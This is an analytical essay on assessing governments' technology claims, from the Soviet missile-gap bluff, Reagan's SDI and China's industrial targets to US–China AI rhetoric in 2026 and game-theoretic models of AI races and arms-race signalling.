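Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, told British and American officers in the spring of 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax, and that Khrushchev wanted to create the impression of a huge programme that hardly existed. His account was credible because the photographs, a completely separate source, agreed with it. His word alone would not have been enough, since a planted agent could have said the same.

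The estimates fell only after a delay. In June 1961 most agencies still put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers, and wrote that the lack of evidence could mean either good Soviet security or a small programme. On September 21 they cut the figure to between 10 and 25. When Inlow first read Penkovsky's report, he recognised that the evidence gathered in three urgent years "really hadn't been much". Better photographs also narrowed the forecasts. In June 1961 most agencies projected 200 to 400 launchers for mid-1964, while a later estimate in State Department records gave 205 to 235 for the same date.

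### Did Khrushchev know?

The missile claims were a bluff only if Khrushchev knew they were false. *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Horelick and Rush, 1965) treats them as an attempt to deceive the West for political ends, and compares what Soviet leaders threatened with what they could do. Mihalka relies heavily on this RAND study.

Later evidence supports them. When Khrushchev's son Sergei asked him why he exaggerated, Khrushchev replied that the number of missiles "wasn't so important", and that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. Drawing on Soviet leadership records, the historian Tim Naftali says in the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that the Soviets feared an American attack. He says that in late 1959 Khrushchev decided to cut his conventional forces and invest in missiles that would take years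 to arrive. Khrushchev needed to hide his weakness in the meantime. He could also check whether the bluff was working, because a Soviet spy, the American Army officer William Whalen, had access to the secret estimates.

The speech of February 5, 1959 is less clearly a bluff. American analysts saw construction at Polyarnyy Ural, in the far north, that looked like preparation for SS-6 missiles, though the work stopped during 1959. So Khrushchev may have been describing, with some exaggeration, a force he still expected to build. When he spoke of a stockpile in November, he could hardly have believed it.

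### The exposure

The Kennedy administration knew that the missile gap was in America's favour before it was ready to admit it. Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy's deputy secretary of defence, told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that officials had reached this conclusion by February or March 1961. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara told reporters the same, which embarrassed the White House. In September the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had promoted the idea of a Soviet missile lead, published the main finding of the new secret estimate four days after it was completed.

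Official confirmation came on October 21, 1961, in *Address by Roswell L. Gilpatric*, a speech to business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia. Time's *Our Real Strength* printed long extracts. Gilpatric said that the United States could hit back after a surprise attack with a force "at least as extensive as what the Soviets can deliver by striking first". He listed American bombers but did not give a Soviet missile count or mention satellites. Real Time 1960s' *Kennedy spokesman anyone who attacks U.S. will be destroyed* quotes him saying that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to take the Kremlin's boasts at face value. Moscow could infer from the speech that Washington knew the boasts were false, but not how it knew.

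Gilpatric explained why he gave the speech in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986). Khrushchev was pressing the Western powers to leave Berlin, and Washington wanted to show him that it was not afraid. It also wanted its European allies to spend more on conventional forces, which they would do more readily if they stopped fearing Soviet missiles. Kennedy read the speech in advance, and the State Department cleared it.

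Soviet leaders quickly lowered their claims from superiority to equality. They had no evidence of their own that anyone would accept, so they cited Kennedy. In January 1962 Malinovsky said that Kennedy had once admitted that the two countries were equally strong, and in May Khrushchev said that Kennedy had told him so personally.

### Did exposure lead to Cuba?

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began secretly sending nuclear missiles to Cuba. Mihalka argues that the exposure of the Soviet bluff drove Khrushchev to do this. Khrushchev's foreign policy had depended on an apparent lead in missiles, he had no satisfactory ICBM in production, and shorter-range missiles in Cuba could reach the United States at once. A CIA staff study likewise describes the deployment as an alternative to a crash ICBM programme. The launcher counts are consistent with this explanation. The Soviets had 38 ICBM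 launchers in mid-1962 and planned about 40 launchers for shorter-range missiles in Cuba, which would have roughly doubled their ability to strike the United States with land-based missiles.

But this evidence shows a shortage of missiles, which Khrushchev would have faced whether or not Gilpatric had spoken. The news was also out before the speech. Khrushchev had other reasons to put missiles in Cuba, including defending the island after the failed American-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, and the American missiles in Turkey. In WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Gilpatric did not consider the missiles in Cuba a "major strategic move" and thought they mattered more for Berlin and NATO.

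Mihalka infers Khrushchev's motive mainly from the order of events, and acknowledges that little direct evidence of Soviet strategic aims had emerged. Exposure of the bluff probably made a quick remedy more attractive, because a leader whose bluff still works can wait for real missiles, but it is hard to conclude more than that from the evidence.

The bluff also helped hide the missiles in Cuba. On September 11, 1962, three days after the first missiles arrived there, TASS said Soviet rockets were so powerful that there was no need to look for launch sites abroad. Anyone who still believed the Soviet Union had a large ICBM force had a reason to believe this denial.

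### Saddam Hussein's two audiences

Khrushchev wanted to impress Washington, which believed his claims. Saddam Hussein, the ruler of Iraq, wanted to frighten one audience but needed to reassure another. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons under inspection. Iraq destroyed many of them that summer, but it did so secretly and kept poor records, so it could not later prove what it had done.

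In December 2002 Iraq told the UN, in a declaration of some 12,000 pages, that it had no banned weapons. This main claim was true. Inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections over the following months and found no stockpiles. American officials took gaps in the records and years of obstruction as signs of concealment, and the United States invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that then searched the country, reported in 2004 that Iraq had held no significant stockpiles for years.

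In prison, Saddam told his FBI interrogator, George Piro, that he had worried more about showing weakness to Iran, which had fought Iraq for eight years in the 1980s, than about how Washington would react to his refusal to readmit inspectors. If this account is right, he wanted Tehran to suspect that he still had the weapons and Washington to accept that he didn't. Speaking to two audiences at once can keep a speaker honest, but Saddam couldn't reassure Washington without revealing his weakness to Iran.

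His account may be too neat, because he was a prisoner explaining a disaster and had reason to present a muddle as a deliberate policy. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who worked from captured Iraqi records, argued in 2020 that much of the ambiguity arose because officials who had cheated earlier feared punishment if they revealed more, and because the regime could not make its own people cooperate fully. In either case, American analysts made the same mistake as in the missile gap when they discounted searches that found nothing.

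### Signs of a bluff, tested on true claims

A sign is useful only if it appears more often with false claims than with true ones. Several features of the missile claims look suspicious in hindsight, but true Soviet claims of the same period had some of them too:

| Sign | In the missile claims | In true Soviet claims |
|---|---|---|
| No total | Khrushchev never gave the size of the ICBM force | Soviet media also withheld data on real weapons |
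| Words that outrun events | Production went from "set up" to "mastered" in three months | A marshal wrote of "super-long-range" rockets 12 days before TASS announced the ICBM test |
| Proof borrowed from another feat | Malinovsky cited a rocket sent past the Moon as proof of Soviet missile power | The space launches did prove that Soviet rockets could reach America |
| Missing traces | Few tests, no confirmed bases, no sign of the workforce | The U-2 photographed the test site, and radios picked up Sputnik |
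| Retreat under scrutiny | Superiority became equality | Moscow had no need to retreat over Sputnik |

The lack of a total is almost no evidence of a bluff, because Soviet secrecy covered real weapons too. Rapid changes in wording are only slightly better evidence. It is more useful to notice when a state offers a space success as proof of its missile strength, because an analyst can then ask how many missiles it has. A rocket that reaches the Moon can also reach Washington, but its flight doesn't show how many others exist.

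A retreat is good evidence but usually comes too late to help. It can also mislead because, according to Mihalka, the Soviets exaggerated their forces when they were weak and played them down when they were strong.

Missing traces are the most useful sign of a bluff, provided that a true claim would leave traces and that someone has looked for them properly. Hundreds of missile bases would have left traces, and so would a factory making millions of advanced chips, which needs machines, materials, staff and customers. A single prototype may leave almost none, so by this test the silence around the machine in Shenzhen would have wrongly looked like proof that it did not exist.

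## Recognise a claim that binds the speaker

Khrushchev gave up his missile claims without much political damage. Within months of Gilpatric's speech he was talking about equality instead of superiority, and he stayed in power for three more years. In 1983 Ronald Reagan offered Americans the prospect of a defence that would make nuclear weapons useless. He held on to that claim in 1986, when he turned down the most sweeping arms agreement the superpowers had ever discussed because it would have confined the research to laboratories. Anyone asking a government to accept a limit that conflicts with its claims has to estimate how much a retreat would hurt the speaker.

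### The price of backing down

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) is the best-known account of that cost. It models a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which is larger the longer the public confrontation has lasted.

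Suppose a disputed island is worth 100 to a leader. He has an even chance of winning a war for it, and his losses from the war would be 70. Fighting is then worth 50 − 70 = −20, so he would rather give up the island, which leaves him at 0. If he has threatened war in public and voters would punish a retreat by 30, backing down is worth −30, so he prefers to fight and his bluff has become a commitment. A rival who understands this should concede, but if the rival has also made threats, the two may fight a war that neither wanted.

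In Fearon's model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. He concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more believably than dictatorships. A president who tells voters that the country is ahead in technology might likewise reject an agreement that he would have accepted before the boast.

Researchers disagree about how often leaders are punished for backing down. In 2007 the political scientist Michael Tomz asked Americans to judge a president who stayed out of a foreign war. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher among people who had read that the president first threatened to send troops. Respondents complained about his inconsistency and lost credibility, as the theory predicts. But Trager and Vavreck point out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz found no evidence that presidents can raise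 the penalty in stages before the fighting starts, as Fearon's model requires. Another survey, by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, found that the penalty was much smaller when the president could cite new information. New information about AI appears every month, so a leader who wants to drop a claim about it should usually have an excuse.

The historical evidence is even less favourable. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched the crises since 1945 for leaders who had suffered simply for failing to carry out a threat, and found hardly any. Leaders usually leave themselves loopholes, and voters care more about whether a policy is sensible than whether it matches an earlier speech. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for an empty threat to do so.

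When a leader makes a public commitment, an observer can easily get cause and effect the wrong way round. In 1898 Britain and France confronted each other at Fashoda, on the Nile. By the time Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, published his hard-line letters to the French, the British public was already angry and ministers were pressing him to be firmer than he wished. Publishing the letters looks like a leader tying his own hands, but the commitment followed from opinion at home and did little to create it.

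Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar verdict in a 2012 study of great-power crises. As Slantchev summarises his argument, democratic leaders avoid tying their hands, and their opponents ignore the commitments they do make. Slantchev objects that the theory doesn't specify which kinds of government can generate audience costs. That is true of the model, which takes the strength of each audience as given, but Fearon himself drew the conclusion about democracies, so it is fair to test it.

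A better defence is that leaders who expect punishment don't bluff, so the largest audience costs may never appear in the historical record. Snyder and Borghard reply that some leaders do back down, and that historians can see what happened to them. On balance, an analyst should demonstrate a domestic penalty in each case rather than assume it. The costs may also depend on what the retreat achieves. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) suggests that a country will accept a large audience cost today only if it expects the resulting peace to last.

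### Audiences in China

A leader who faces no elections can still lose his job. *Autocratic Audience Costs* (Weeks 2008) argues that a threat binds such a leader if powerful groups at home disapprove of backing down and can and will act together to punish him for it. Outsiders must also be able to see that risk, or the threat will not impress them. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, and the party newspaper Pravda then condemned "bragging and bluster" among other faults. His colleagues had many other grievances, including bad harvests, so his missile boasts were at most a contributing cause.

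Jessica Chen Weiss argues that Chinese leaders can also bind themselves by allowing nationalist protests. Such protests are hard to stop and may turn against the government, so permitting them shows resolve. In 1999 Beijing allowed demonstrations after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade. In 2001 it prevented protests after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, which Weiss reads as a sign that it wanted to settle.

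In 2019 Weiss and Allan Dafoe reported two survey experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes. Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened force. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government did not carry out. They were also more satisfied with restraint when the government justified it by pointing to future success.

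Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on technology claims. If the result carries over, a percentage with a deadline should bind Beijing more than talk of "breakthroughs", and officials should be able to soften the effect of missing the deadline by promising a later success.

### What to look for

Claims bind speakers through pride and reputation, through money and the institutions built with it, and through promises to other states. Each leaves marks that an outsider can check:

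| What binds the speaker | Marks of a strong commitment | Marks of a weak one |
|---|---|---|
| Pride and reputation | The leader makes the claim himself, with a number or date, and opponents quote it back at him | A spokesman makes it, in words that many outcomes would satisfy |
| Money and institutions | A budget that grows, an agency with its own staff, firms and regions that live off the programme | A plan with no money or office attached |
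| Promises to other states | A signed text, a date or quantity, and a partner able to check and retaliate | Separate national statements with different wording |

A leader's pride usually matters only while that leader is in office. Kennedy's campaign talk of a missile gap embarrassed him, but it hardly mattered to his successors. An agency can outlast several leaders. A promise to another state lasts while that state can punish a breach, and it often includes terms for withdrawal. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences, let either party withdraw on six months' notice, and the United States did so in 2002.

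### Reagan's missile shield

In a televised speech on March 23, 1983, Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He had no such system to show and acknowledged the work might continue into the next century. His secretary of state, George Shultz, had learned of the passage only two days before.

In 1984 the Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization to run the promised programme, known as SDI, and Congress voted it billions of dollars, though less than Reagan wanted. Britain and West Germany signed agreements to take part in the research. Both superpowers had already promised in the ABM Treaty not to develop or test defences based in space, but in 1985 the administration announced a new reading of the treaty that would permit such tests.

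Reagan met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Reykjavik on October 11 and 12, 1986. By the last afternoon they were discussing halving their strategic weapons within five years and getting rid of ballistic missiles within ten. Each said he would be willing to abolish all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev's condition was that for ten years both countries would keep to the ABM Treaty and test space-based defences only in laboratories. Reagan refused, and they went home without an agreement.

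According to the American notes of the session, Reagan said he had promised the American people not to give up SDI, and that critics on the right were already attacking him. Gorbachev answered that Moscow would call him a fool if he let the Americans test in space. Both men were describing audience costs, but neither statement proves much, because a negotiator gains by exaggerating the trouble a concession would cause him at home.

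Historians disagree about what held Reagan back. Paul Lettow, in a 2005 book, argues that Reagan sincerely wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and saw the shield as the way to do it. Frances FitzGerald, in *Way Out There in the Blue* (2000), stresses politics, arguing that the speech answered a popular movement to freeze nuclear arsenals and that the technology for a shield did not exist. Robert McFarlane, who helped prepare the speech and later became national security adviser, had hoped to trade the programme for cuts in Soviet missiles.

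The institutions mattered at Reykjavik too. Richard Perle, a Pentagon official in the delegation, said he told Reagan that Congress would not keep paying for a programme confined to the laboratory. Shultz and the arms negotiator Paul Nitze thought useful research could continue for years under the limit. If they were right, Reagan would have given up very little by accepting, and his refusal looks more like conviction.

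Belief seems the better explanation. Reagan could not run for a third term, so voters could do little to punish him. He had worried about the lack of any missile defence since at least 1979, when he visited the American warning centre inside a Colorado mountain. He also kept offering to share the technology with Moscow, which a man protecting a bargaining chip would have had little reason to do. Commitment better explains why McFarlane's trade never happened. Once the president had promoted SDI as a way to save lives, his aides could not easily trade it for cuts in Soviet missiles.

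In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped tying an agreement on intermediate-range missiles to SDI, and that December he and Reagan signed a treaty eliminating them. He got a deal by choosing a subject that did not challenge Reagan's claim. In 1993 the Clinton administration ended SDI, which had not produced a shield, but kept the organization under a new name. That organization's successor, the Missile Defense Agency, still exists.

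### What Beijing does with a missed target

In May 2015 the State Council, China's cabinet, published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that called for China to supply 70 percent of its own "core basic components and key basic materials" by 2025. Foreign reports often describe this as a target of 70 percent self-sufficiency in chips, but the target covers much more than chips.

China fell far short on chips. The market research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China made about 16 percent of the chips the country bought in 2020, by value. Chinese-owned companies made only about 6 percent, because foreign firms ran many of the factories. IC Insights expected the overall share to reach 19 percent by 2025, and later estimates are a little higher but still far below 70 percent. Other parts of the plan went much better. Its technical roadmap aimed for sales of 3 million Chinese-brand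 electric and plug-in cars in 2025, and buyers in China bought about 11 million electric and plug-in cars of all brands in 2024.

Beijing stopped using the name long before the deadline. In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs aimed at the plan, and in March 2019 Premier Li Keqiang left it out of his annual report to the legislature, which had regularly mentioned it. That month Lou Jiwei, a former finance minister, called the plan a waste of public money. In April the authorities removed him as head of the national social security fund. He was 68 and may have been due to retire, but officials in a similar position could easily have concluded that criticising the target was riskier than missing it.

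In 2022 the party did investigate officials in charge of chips, including the head of the state's main chip investment fund and the minister of industry. The official grounds were suspected breaches of discipline and law. Disappointment over chips may have prompted the cases, but the public record doesn't show it.

Beijing's spending is a better guide to what it felt bound to do. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a report by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, puts the state chip fund, or "Big Fund", at 139 billion yuan in its first phase, 204 billion in its second and 340 billion in a third announced in 2024. The third phase is almost as large as the first two combined. MERICS calls the results mixed and mentions the collapse of Tsinghua Unigroup, a prominent chipmaker. So Beijing responded to a missed target by spending more and saying less about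 the number. In April 2025 Xi called for "self-reliance and self-strengthening" in AI, a goal with no percentage or date by which to judge whether it has been missed.

The 2017 national AI plan set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. By 2030, China's AI theory, technology and applications should reach a "world-leading level", and the country should become the world's 主要 centre of AI innovation. English versions often translate 主要 as "primary", while MERICS uses "major". China would have to overtake the United States to become the primary centre, but it could already claim to be a major one.

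The plan's economic targets are more precise but still give officials some freedom. They were a core AI industry worth 400 billion yuan by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. In January 2026 the industry ministry estimated that the figure for 2025 had passed 1.2 trillion, but the government decides which companies count as "core". The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 added adoption targets, such as more than 90 percent penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2030. If China is still behind in the best models that year, officials will be able to point to adoption. To judge whether the leadership goal binds Beijing, an analyst should therefore watch whether Xi himself repeats 2030 as a date for leading the world, and what he spends on it.

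### "Whoever wins AI wins"

American leaders make their claim in the present tense. On September 13, 2026, at his golf resort in Ireland, President Trump said that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He was responding to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had said the day before that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed. Trump accepted that some regulation was necessary but blamed the warnings on "negative forces", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, also wanted "some guardrails", but not if they meant losing the American lead.

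Trump held this position through the autumn. On the day of the September summit in Washington, he wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi spoke of keeping it under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. In the Chinese foreign ministry's account, he called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but the account describes no safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

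Trump's claim that America is "leading" has only some of the marks of a strong commitment, though it could look as if his boast has trapped him. He makes the claim himself and repeats it, but "leading" has no number or date, and, as the last sections showed, many measures could support it. He could sign a modest safety agreement and still say that America was ahead. He has also long opposed guardrails, so the policy probably came before the claim, as at Fashoda. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, writes that Trump sees AI as a contest with China and that his allies consider the companies' fears overblown or self-serving.

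It is also unclear whether American voters would punish him for accepting limits. Americans in both parties were complaining about data centres, Democrats were calling for a slower pace, and the Republicans lost the November midterm elections. Money and institutions probably bind him more tightly than voters do. The companies building data centres need growth to continue, and his administration has backed them where local Republicans have not.

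Trump's behaviour suggests that he rejects limits when he thinks they would lose the United States its lead. In September the American and Chinese governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which does not slow either country's AI development. In November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne. A negotiator could test this explanation by proposing a limit that would slow American and Chinese laboratories equally. If Trump refused even when inspectors could confirm Chinese compliance, his refusal would be better explained by pride, belief or industry pressure than by fear of losing the lead.

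### Promising not to abuse a lead

A country that claims to be winning may also need to reassure the loser, which is the subject of *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Liam Patell and Oliver Guest. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will let any country threaten its rivals' survival, which they call "trampling", but a rival could attack first just because it fears this.

The power shift problem is that Washington could gain more from domination than it would lose through any ordinary penalty for breaking its promise. After the shift, other governments could do little to punish Washington, and American voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary if they gained from it.

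Spending money up front does not help either, because an aggressive government would spend at least as much as a restrained one to avoid being attacked.

The type shift problem is that a sincere government may change. Let *p* be the probability that a restrained government turns aggressive before it gains the advantage, *V* the rival's loss if trampled, and *c* the rival's cost of attacking first. The rival holds back only if

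*p* × *V* ≤ *c*, or *p* ≤ *c*/*V*

If the rival would lose 10 in a war and 100 if it were trampled, even a 15 percent chance that the speaker will change its mind is too high for the rival to accept, because its expected loss would be 15. An election can easily push the chance higher.

Reagan ran into both problems at Reykjavik when he offered to share missile defences. Gorbachev replied that the United States would not even share equipment for dairies. Reagan also had little more than two years left in office, so one of his successors would have had to keep the promise.

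But the calculation above assumes that the rival is certain the advantage is coming. Suppose it sees a 40 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if so, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get there first. It then faces a 20 percent chance of American dominance, and the condition becomes 0.2 × *p* × 100 ≤ 10. The rival will now hold back as long as *p* is no more than 50 percent. Weak assurances can then be enough, and they need not last for ever if the rival expects to catch up.

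The paper suggests combining several measures, since none would be enough alone. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Congress could require consultation before a first strike. More speculatively, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country that could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. Each measure would leave evidence that a rival could look for, though checking that no secret models exist would be extremely difficult.

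Claims meant to reassure can also alarm a rival. If the Pentagon published rules for weapons designed by AI, Beijing might infer that such weapons were close. Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" is worse, because a rival that takes it literally should think it more likely both that a decisive advantage exists and that Washington wants one.

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi at their November meeting that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The remark may well have been sincere, but the assurance lasts only while both men hold power, and Trump must leave office in January 2029. The agreement on military decisions would mean more if it bound their successors, but even then it would offer limited comfort, because a human can order an attack too.

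## Judge what the claim does to a race

A claim can change what a rival does even if it is false and the speaker could drop it tomorrow. In a race, each side speeds up, or spends less on safety, because it believes the other may get there first. A boast that makes the speaker look close can therefore do harm even with no technical progress behind it. Theorists disagree about when governments are safer knowing more about each other.

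### Close rivals and distant ones

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds its AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

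Suppose two laboratories have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9, with e = 1 and µ = 2. If both know these figures, the weaker laboratory can score 0.9 by dropping every precaution. The stronger one can then keep a safety level of only 0.3, which equals its lead, and the risk of disaster is 70 percent. If each knows only its own capability, each does best by choosing a safety level of half that capability. The stronger laboratory chooses 0.6 and still wins, and the risk is 40 percent.

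Now suppose the capabilities are 1.8 and 0.4. If both laboratories know this, the stronger one can take every precaution and still win, so there is no risk. If each knows only its own capability, the stronger one chooses a safety level of 0.9 and the risk is 10 percent. Knowing each other's capabilities makes the race safer when the rival is far behind and more dangerous when the rival is close.

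The model's formulas average over all possible capabilities. For two teams, the risk of disaster in percent is:

| µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability, even its own | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 19 | 23 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 56 | 42 |

Ignorance is safest in every row. In 2013 the three authors thought AI research was close to that state, because teams knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Developers now test their own models constantly, so the last two columns are more relevant. Between those columns, more information does harm when µ is 2, but helps when µ is 1 and enmity is moderate.

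### When a small lead decides the race

In that model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

Here e is the usual mathematical constant, and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 wins 55 percent of the time if m is 2, and 88 percent of the time if m is 20. Cutting corners improves a state's chance of winning only a little when m is low, so states take more care. When m is extremely high, the model becomes the same as the earlier one.

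They find that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when leads are highly decisive. In the example they plot, public knowledge becomes riskier at m = 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time. Below m = 6, the benefit of discovering that a rival is far behind outweighs the harm of discovering that it is close.

The atomic bomb illustrates decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long the work would take, and they pressed ahead in secret. They later tested the bomb even though the physicist Edward Teller had worried that such an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which his colleagues had calculated was improbable. But the United States had also entered the war by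 1942, which is enough to explain the secrecy and the hurry.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also sort four historical cases by the size of the gap and how much each side knew. They count the missile gap as a dangerous race in which Americans wrongly believed they were far behind. But the United States learned in 1961 that it was ahead, with 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and it had more than 1,000 by 1965. If knowing about a wide gap calms a race, the building should have slowed. Their example of a secret programme that provoked no race is South Africa, which assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979, but its neighbours could hardly have raced anyway.

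Both models assume the information is true. Suppose the laboratory with a capability of 0.4 claims 1.6 and its rival, at 1.8, believes it. The rival will cut its safety level from 1 to 0.2, so the boast alone raises the risk from zero to 80 percent. An American official who exaggerates how close China is, perhaps to win a bigger budget, can have the same effect on American laboratories.

Exaggerating one's own lead can be harmful too. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, analyses when the side that is behind uses a technology before learning to make it safe. In that analysis, a moderately hostile laggard waits until it has caught up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the broader result that a wide gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. So telling Beijing that America is far ahead might discourage it from competing or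 make it reckless, depending on how much it fears an American victory.

### Talking about intentions

Talk can also calm a race, even if the speaker gives up nothing by talking. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) studies two governments deciding whether to build a new weapon. Each would rather that neither built it, but would build it if it expected the other to.

Suppose being left without the weapon costs a government 10, and having it alone brings a gain of 0.4. The cost of building is private, and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. One government in 20 has a cost below 0.4 and will build whatever the other does. A government that fears meeting one of these should build if its own cost is below

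0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.88

That includes 11 percent of governments. Those just above 0.88 now face an 11 percent chance that the other government builds, instead of 5 percent, so some of them build too. The share rises to 18 percent, then 27, 37, 50, 65, 82 and finally 100. Both governments are then certain to build, although there was a 90 percent chance that neither wanted the weapon for its own sake.

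Now suppose each government first announces that it is a hawk or a dove. In one possible outcome, governments with the lowest costs and those with high costs say "dove", and those in between say "hawk". If both say "hawk", neither builds. If they say different things, both build. If both say "dove", only the low-cost governments build. The governments in between accept a higher chance of a race because they most want to match what the other side does, and saying "hawk" removes their uncertainty about what that will be. With the numbers above, the paper's equations imply that neither side builds in 44 percent of cases. If only one government in 200 would build regardless, the figure is 73 percent.

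Dovish official statements come from both peaceful leaders and the most aggressive ones. Baliga and Sjöström compare Winston Churchill, who sincerely proposed a pause in building battleships before the First World War, with Hitler, who in 1935 signed a limit on the German fleet that he did not intend to keep. Their example of a hawk is Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an evil empire and later reached arms agreements with it.

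These cases illustrate the theory but do not test it, and there is always another outcome in which nobody listens. The hopeful result also holds only if the gain from being ahead is small. A government that believes "whoever wins AI wins" would build even if its rival did not, and talk cannot help much if both sides believe this.

Silence can also calm a rivalry. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, consider a small state that might have advanced weapons and a big one that might attack it. Suppose the small state would lose 100 in an attack, weapons cost 20, and there is a 30 percent chance that the big state is the kind that attacks only the defenceless. If inspectors reveal everything, an unarmed state expects to lose 30, so it buys weapons. If doubt cuts the chance of attack to 10 percent, an unarmed state expects to lose only 10, so it stays unarmed.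 Doubt deters attack only if some states like it do arm, since otherwise the big state would know that a silent state was unarmed.

The drawback of ambiguity is that the big state sometimes attacks a country that turns out to be armed. The paper's examples of ambiguity are Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and Saddam Hussein's Iraq. In AI, demanding proof of a claim may push a weak rival to acquire the capability it was only hinting at. But the model assumes that the big state cannot credibly promise to leave an unarmed rival alone. If it could, inspections would be far less dangerous for the weak state.

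### Perón's fusion reactor

On March 24, 1951, President Juan Perón announced that Argentina had achieved "the controlled liberation of atomic energy" from hydrogen, meaning nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun. He promised that people would buy energy in half-litre bottles, like milk. The claim rested on the work of Ronald Richter, an Austrian-born scientist with a laboratory on an island in a mountain lake. *Proyecto Huemul*, by the international fusion project ITER, puts the cost at close to 250 million of today's euros and says that Richter relied on a Geiger counter to detect fusion.

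Scientists did not believe it. More than two weeks later, Time's *Energy of the Pampas* reported that they were still calling it "the baloney bomb". In July 1952 Perón was still promising an atomic power plant within two years. By January 1953 the magazine of the American Institute of Physics (AIP) had relayed reports that the government had arrested Richter.

The claim nevertheless helped start American fusion research. Lyman Spitzer, a Princeton astrophysicist working on the hydrogen bomb, heard the news from his father by telephone and spent a skiing holiday thinking about how to hold a gas that hot. OSTI's *Origins of U.S. International Fusion Collaborations*, a US Energy Department history, records that he took his ideas to the Atomic Energy Commission on May 11 and submitted a report on July 23. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), the commission went on to fund experiments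 at Princeton, Los Alamos and Livermore, although the Argentine results had quickly proved spurious. By 1958 the Princeton work was a $34 million project, according to the headline of an article in the university's alumni magazine (Ellis, 1958).

Richter's announcement made Spitzer ask a question that he was unusually well equipped to answer. He could pursue it without believing Richter, so discrediting the claim did nothing to stop him.

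Fusion research would almost certainly have happened anyway. *60 Years of Fusion Research*, a history on an enthusiasts' forum, says a small British group had begun work in the late 1940s. In Moscow, Andrei Sakharov and Igor Tamm had been designing a magnetic reactor since 1950. *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion* (Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov, 2001) reports that the Soviet government approved what was apparently the world's first national fusion programme on May 5, 1951.

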